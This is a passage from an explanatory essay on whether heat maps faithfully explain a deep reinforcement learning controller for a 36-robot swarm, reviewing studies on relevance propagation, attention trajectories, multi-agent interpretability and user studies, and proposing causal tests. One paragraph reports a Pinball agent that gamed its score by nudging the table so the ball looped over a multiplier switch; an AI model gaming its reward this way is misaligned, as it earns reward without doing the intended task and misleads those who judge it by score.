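| LED recoloured | turn remains | turn disappears | turn remains |
| Both recoloured | turn disappears | turn disappears | turn disappears |

The experimenter records all six Q-values and the chosen wheel speeds at that one step, so errors cannot accumulate. Every robot sees both landmarks during training, so the recoloured landmark is a familiar input. As before, the experiment also needs a version with the LED off.

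Moving the objects is an even stronger test. If the robot steers by the landmark, moving it from the left of the image to the right should change a left turn into a right turn. An unfamiliar image might disturb the controller, but it would be unlikely to reverse the turn in hundreds of different scenes. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly assigns each feature an action, not just a score. It links food north of Pac-Man with moving north and a ghost in the same place with moving away, whereas a heat map can mark both equally brightly.

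The same scenes would also test the heat maps. For each scene, the experimenter makes a Grad-CAM map of the difference between the Q-values for turning left and turning right, and adds up the heat on the landmark. The experimenter then checks whether recolouring the landmark changes that difference more in scenes where the landmark has more heat. Large objects tend to collect more heat and may also have larger effects, so the heat should predict the effect better than the landmark's size in the image does. If it does, the map is faithful in this respect, for this controller and these scenes. If the landmark has just as much heat in scenes where recolouring it does not change the difference, the map is wrong about those scenes.

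A separate comparison would use ordinary Grad-CAM maps of a single Q-value, like Nie's. These maps might correctly predict how much that Q-value falls when the landmark changes colour, but the other five Q-values might fall with it, so that the robot still turns left. The maps would then be faithful to the network's estimate of future reward, but they would not explain why the robot turned left.

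## Can pictures of single frames explain a whole policy or a swarm?

A heat map covers one robot, one pair of camera frames and one of six actions, so even an entirely accurate map can leave most of the swarm's behaviour unexplained. In a full-length episode, 36 robots make 3,000 decisions each, for a total of 108,000 decisions and 648,000 possible maps. Nie's conclusions are much broader than a single map, covering the strategy that the network learned and the pattern that the 36 robots form together. Supporting these conclusions with a few maps requires generalising across moments and robots, and often from one trained network to others.

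### One reward setting, two directions

The clockwise and anticlockwise swarms had the same listed rewards, so it is risky to generalise from one network. Nie observed that the robots gradually settle into one direction or the other during training, and thinks they do so because it avoids collisions and saves time.

Nothing in the task seems to favour either direction. Reflecting the arena in the line that joins the two landmarks leaves the landmarks in place and swaps left and right in every camera image. The rewards stay the same because they count pixels regardless of side. The wheel settings also come in mirrored pairs, except for stopping and driving straight ahead, which are their own mirror images. If the obstacles are placed symmetrically, every anticlockwise controller therefore has a mirror-image clockwise controller that earns the same reward. Which one training produces probably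 depends on the random starting weights and the first episodes.

The importance of an image region may therefore be specific to one trained network rather than to the task. Nie calls the upper left and the centre important only "for the selected model", which circled anticlockwise. Covering the upper left reduced that controller's median arrivals by 67 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the upper right. A mirrored policy, which would circle clockwise, should depend on the upper right instead.

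One could build the mirrored controller without training by flipping the camera frames and infrared readings and swapping the wheel speeds. It would depend on the upper right by construction, so testing it would only check that the simulator is symmetrical. The informative test needs controllers that learned to circle clockwise by themselves. Suppose ten of twenty trained controllers circle clockwise. If direction had no effect on which upper corner mattered more, and either corner were equally likely to, the probability that all ten depended more on the upper right would be only 1 in 1,024.

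Averaging over all twenty controllers would hide the effect. With ten of each kind and losses like those above, the average loss from covering either upper corner would be 53 per cent, which matches none of the controllers. The experimenter has to sort the controllers by what their swarms do before averaging anything, including heat maps.

In principle, the circling direction could also not be stored in the network, and each swarm could settle on one in each episode. This seems unlikely for the controller in the grey-square test, because every episode with the upper left covered had fewer arrivals than any episode with the upper right covered. The two ranges would probably have overlapped if the swarm had sometimes circled the other way.

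### Adding up maps over time

Even for a single network, a few frames are a poor basis for claims about a policy. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made one of the early attempts to replace selected frames with a measurement. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, in which the pixels' shares *R*ₚ add up to the network's output *f*(*x*):

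Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

They then calculated the relative relevance of each object in Breakout, the mean relevance of its pixels divided by the mean relevance of all pixels in the frame. A value of 1 means the object's pixels are no more relevant than the average pixel. Over six training runs, the ball became prominent first, then the paddle, and finally the corners of the playing field, where the trained agent digs tunnels through the bricks.

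Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret this sequence as a sign that the agent was developing strategic behaviour. The agent did dig tunnels, which is some evidence for their interpretation beyond the maps themselves. But Atrey and colleagues later found, for a different kind of Breakout agent, that the brightness around a tunnel changed when they moved the tunnel sideways. High relevance at the corners could therefore mean that the network has learned something about corners but has no general concept of a tunnel.

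Their Pinball example makes a better case for the maps. After long training, relevance was concentrated on a few high-scoring switches, and the flippers had disappeared from the maps. The researchers then watched the games in which this happened and saw that the agent never used the flippers. It moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a multiplier, then nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over the switch and scoring indefinitely. Judged by its score alone, the agent would have seemed an excellent player. The maps helped the researchers see where to look, and the recorded games confirmed the explanation.

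An average can also hide that a network uses different strategies in different situations. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis to reveal these strategies. It makes relevance maps for many images and automatically groups similar maps, and a person then inspects the groups. In an image classifier that recognised horses, they found four groups. One contained maps that marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two marked a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the classification, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse.

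The swarm's heat maps would suit this kind of analysis. A robot may steer by the landmark when it can see it and by its companions' LEDs when it can't, and averaging over both situations would make it look as if the robot always uses a little of each. It would be better to group the maps by the share of heat on landmarks, LEDs, obstacles and background than to group the raw pictures. Grouping the raw pictures would separate a landmark on the left from a landmark on the right even if the robot followed the same rule.

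### Attention trajectories

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned such shares into a more systematic method. By "attention" they mean the share of relevance that falls on an object, which has nothing to do with the attention mechanisms that some networks contain. Their procedure for a game like Breakout is as follows:

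1. Collect 50 frames in which every object of interest is visible and no two overlap, and label the pixels of each object.
2. For each frame, find the units in the last hidden layer that together account for at least 90 per cent of the relevance to the output.
3. Trace each of these units back to the pixels, and add up the relevance within each object.
4. Weight each unit's result by the unit's own relevance, add the results, and average over the frames.
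5. Repeat this at later stages of training with the same 50 frames.

Because the frames never change, a change in the profile must come from the network's weights, which isn't true of the swarm pictures.

The researchers trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. DQN and its variant QR-DQN learn action values from stored experience, while A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods. Agents of all four types moved their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle early in training, before their scores improved noticeably. Their attention later diverged, and the researchers changed the colour of the bricks to find out whether the difference mattered.

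| Algorithm | Attention on bricks | Final score | Change in score with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 60% | about 200 | approaching −100% |
| QR-DQN | about 60% | about 400 | approaching −100% |
| A2C and PPO | about 20% | about 400 | about 0 |

Recolouring the score display or the wall had no measurable effect on any of them. QR-DQN scored about the same as the actor-critic agents but was far more fragile, a weakness that could be seen in the profile but not in the score. Still, the evidence compares only two algorithms with two others, and they differ in many ways besides their attention to bricks. A stricter test would compare the ten agents within one algorithm to see whether those with more attention on the bricks also lose more.

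The percentages also depend on how one adds up the relevance. Suppose a frame has 7,056 pixels, and a ball of 4 pixels receives 10 per cent of the relevance while 1,000 pixels of bricks receive 50 per cent. By total relevance, the bricks score five times as high as the ball. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead divided each object's share of the relevance by its share of the pixels, which gives the ball about 176 and the bricks about 3.5. Neither measure is wrong, but a statement that an agent "attends mostly to the bricks" is clear only if the measure is given. The comparison between algorithms is safer, because the objects had the same sizes for all of them.

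Agents trained with the same algorithm had similar profiles. Separation between algorithms ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the four games, where 0 means that the algorithms cannot be told apart and 1 means complete separation. But these profiles ignore where an object is, so their similarity does not guarantee that findings from one trained controller apply to another. Clockwise and anticlockwise swarms could have identical profiles, with the same share for landmarks, even if one relied on the upper left of the image and the other on the upper right.

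Beylier and colleagues also altered Pong to see how rewards affect attention. One version added a second ball that was worth nothing, and another rewarded the agent for hitting the added ball. Agents attended mainly to the original ball in the first version and to the added ball in the second. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly played the ball that had received more attention, even after the balls had swapped colours. Agents trained with the worthless ball sometimes still went for it, which is consistent with the smaller amount of attention they had given it. Nie's comparison of reward settings lacks this kind of behavioural evidence.

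Their last example is closest to a robot with several senses. A simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press one of four coloured buttons, using vision and proprioception (information about its own joints and forces). The agent attended more to proprioception than to vision, and the researchers suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres paid more attention to the buttons but performed very poorly, averaging −4.5 against 76.4. A more direct test would have been to shift the buttons for the agents trained on fixed ones and see whether they missed.

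This method is attractive for the swarm because relevance propagation reaches every input. A profile could have entries for landmarks, LEDs, obstacles, infrared distances and the destination, whereas Grad-CAM leaves out the last two. The simulator could label the pixels. Finding suitable frames would be harder, because robots constantly hide parts of the landmarks and of each other. Distance and speed matter a great deal to a robot in traffic, and Beylier and colleagues warn that object labels can miss such relations. They also warn that a profile alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature.

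### A formation that no network contains

Adding up maps over time still describes only one robot, not the swarm of 36. As Nie explains, the other robots are part of each robot's environment. During training, every change to the shared policy therefore changes what all the robots see. The robots continue to affect one another after training. If one robot turns, its LED moves in the images of the robots behind it, they turn as well, and the effect travels down the line. A heat map for the last robot may correctly mark the LED ahead, but it doesn't show that the LED is there because of decisions other robots made several steps earlier.

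A pattern can also arise without any network representing it. Suppose every robot heads for its landmark and keeps right when passing oncoming robots. With one landmark at each end of the arena, robots travelling east would collect along the southern side and robots travelling west along the northern side. At each end they would turn left to go back. The swarm would circle anticlockwise, although no robot has any information about a circle. A perfectly faithful heat map would mark a landmark in some frames and an oncoming robot in others. Together, the maps would describe the robots' behaviour rule correctly, but someone would still have to simulate the swarm to discover that the rule produces a circle.

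This rule is invented, and the real controller may work differently. Running the trained controller with 1, 6, 12 and 36 robots would show how much of the circling depends on other robots. A lone robot that still circles anticlockwise must have learned the route from the landmarks and obstacles. If the preference for anticlockwise appears only as robots are added, it comes from how they respond to each other. One could also release a single robot with a clockwise controller among 35 that circle anticlockwise. If it began circling anticlockwise too, its direction would depend more on the other robots than on its own training.

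Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability in this field "anecdotal" and propose ways to change that. They favour explaining trained networks directly over designing simpler ones, because simple designs are hard to scale to many agents. The paper sets out a research programme and contains no experiments. Several of its proposals concern groups:

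- comparing the agents' internal activity to find out which of them play similar roles;
- using Shapley values or relevance propagation to measure each agent's contribution to the team;
- decoding the messages that agents have learned to send each other;
- steering a group by changing its agents' internal activity, for example to make them more cooperative.

Shapley values for individual robots would tell us little about the Hiroshima swarm. Its 36 robots run the same network and start from the same area, so on average each must receive the same value. If the swarm makes 97.5 arrivals, each robot gets credit for about 2.7, which doesn't show how the robots cooperate. Calculating the values exactly would also mean considering 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, groups of robots. Comparing roles is more promising, since identical robots can still lead or follow depending on where they are.

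Steering is the proposal closest to a causal test. The swarm controller's hidden layer produces 128 values. An experimenter could average them over moments when a companion's LED is in view, then subtract the average over similar moments without one to get a difference *d*. During a new episode, the experimenter would replace every robot's hidden values *h* with *h* + *c* · *d*, where *c* sets the strength. If the swarm bunched together more as *c* increased, the network would contain something that promotes following, and the experiment would have linked it to a collective pattern, which a heat map cannot do. Small values of *c* would be the informative ones, because large values would push the network into states that never normally occur.

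Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps have known shortcomings and that other post hoc methods can also create illusions. They ask for better evaluation before anyone relies on these tools, so the proposals do not remove the need for the tests that the swarm pictures still lack.

### What swarm experts want explained

People who work with swarms mostly ask about things that a heat map doesn't contain. In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn sent an online questionnaire to specialists and analysed the answers of 26 who had worked on swarms for at least a year. The questionnaire described a swarm of drones searching for survivors after a hurricane. In one scenario the swarm suddenly stopped on its way, and in another it failed to find all the casualties. The experts suggested explanations for each failure and wrote what they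 would ask to debug it. The table shows how often each topic came up.

| Topic | In explanations | In debugging questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between robots | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Division of tasks | 14 | 8 |
| Design of the system | 5 | 6 |

One expert wanted to know how many robots had detected the casualties. Another asked which features of a casualty the robots had agreed on. Of the reported questions, this is about the closest to one that heat maps could help answer. One could make a map for every robot that saw the casualty and compare the areas marked.

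The scenario influenced these answers. Robots in a rescue swarm have to agree on what they have found and divide up the search, while the round-trip robots have no shared decision to make and communicate only by the colour of their LEDs. If a round-trip swarm stopped moving, an engineer would probably still ask first about the group, such as how many robots are stuck, where the blockage began and whether the robots at the front have lost sight of the landmark.

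The experts, who would have to use the explanations, also described why explaining a swarm is hard. With more robots, there are more explanations than an operator can read, and reading them in an emergency takes time away from the task. Information from the robots may also be missing or out of date. One expert thought that explanation software should measure how truthful, or faithful, its explanations are before showing them to anyone.

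### What people learn from the maps

A picture can help people understand an agent, make them trust it, or be faithful to its network, and each needs its own test. People who have seen bright landmarks on the heat maps may correctly predict that a robot will turn towards its landmark even if it is following a companion's LED, because companions with the same destination tend to be on the same side as the landmark. These people would do well in a prediction test, and their trust in the swarm would usually be justified. Their mistake would show only when a robot had no companions in view.

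Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether explanations helped people understand an agent. They showed 124 students with no training in AI an agent playing a simple strategy game, in which it had to choose one of four objects to attack. At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted the agent's choice, saw what it did, and then saw saliency maps, "reward bars", both or neither, depending on their group. At the end, the students described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

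Reward bars show what kinds of reward the agent expects from each action. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward *c*, and acts on their sum:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ_c Q_c(*s*, *a*)

The swarm's reward also has four parts, so it could use the same method. With invented numbers, the bars for one moment might be:

| Expected reward | Turn left | Drive ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | 3.0 | 3.0 |
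| Seeing more of the landmark | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Seeing more of fellow robots' LEDs | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Collisions | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Q-value | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The robot turns left here because its controller predicts more reward from its companions' LEDs. The bars are faithful in one limited sense, because the robot chooses by their sum. They don't show which pixels led to the prediction, and producing them would require training a new controller.

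Participants who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars, with or without maps, also made a significant difference (p = 0.012), while the effect of maps fell short of significance (p = 0.086). Eight people noticed that the agent was irrationally averse to damaging its own side, and all eight had seen reward bars. Maps seemed to help participants notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 who mentioned this had seen maps, but so had about half of all participants, so ten or more would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

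A later summary in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) says the maps did not clearly help people predict the agent's next action. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) similarly found that, for Pac-Man, maps that marked whole objects were no more helpful for prediction than plain screenshots.

Huber and colleagues then asked whether it matters more which scenes people see or whether the scenes have maps on them. (This is a separate study from the benchmark of perturbation maps that Huber also led.) They trained three deep Q-networks to play Pac-Man with different rewards. One used the ordinary score, one received rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. The 133 participants watched short video summaries of each agent. For half of them,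 the researchers had chosen the scenes at random from normal play. For the other half, an algorithm chose varied scenes in which the decision mattered most, measured by the gap between the two highest Q-values:

*I*(*s*) = highest Q(*s*, *a*) − second-highest Q(*s*, *a*)

Half of each group saw the videos with saliency maps overlaid. The researchers tested understanding by asking which objects were most important to each agent's strategy. They tested whether trust was appropriate by showing participants two agents at a time and asking which one they would choose as a player. Participants were paid a small amount for picking the better one.

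| Videos | Score for naming important objects | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random scenes with maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Selected scenes | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Selected scenes with maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

The choice of scenes made a large difference to understanding, but the maps produced no significant improvement in any column. With random scenes, the maps may even have lowered the score for naming objects. The researchers tested only whether maps raised that score and got p = 0.965, so a test for the opposite effect would have given roughly p = 0.035. They made many comparisons, so this is only a hint, but it is a reason not to assume that an extra picture is harmless. In the same group, the maps seemed to help people choose the better agent (p = 0.062), so understanding and trust may have moved in opposite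 directions.

Participants rarely referred to the maps when they explained their answers. In pilot tests, an agent that had not yet learned what was important spread its attention over the whole screen, and some people thought it was good because it seemed to be considering more information. People could similarly misread the heat map of a swarm robot if it covers landmark, LEDs and horizon alike.

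These results suggest that the swarm study could easily be improved by making heat maps for a varied set of moments when a robot's two best actions have very different Q-values. The maps would then at least cover moments when the robot's choice matters. However, this method would still select moments for one robot at a time, and a chain may form or break up without any single robot in it facing an important decision.

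The user studies cannot show whether the maps are faithful, and Huber and colleagues tested that separately with the parameter randomisation test. The maps depended on the learned weights but hardly reflected the fully connected layers. They therefore could not distinguish one action from another, and even an attentive participant could not have learned from them why Pac-Man went left instead of right.

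A user study of the swarm could test understanding in a way that also bears on faithfulness. After seeing the heat maps, people would predict what a robot will do when its landmark changes colour, or when the companion in front switches off its LED. Their predictions would then be checked in the simulator. People who found the maps convincing but learned nothing from them would do no better than people who had seen only the plain camera images.
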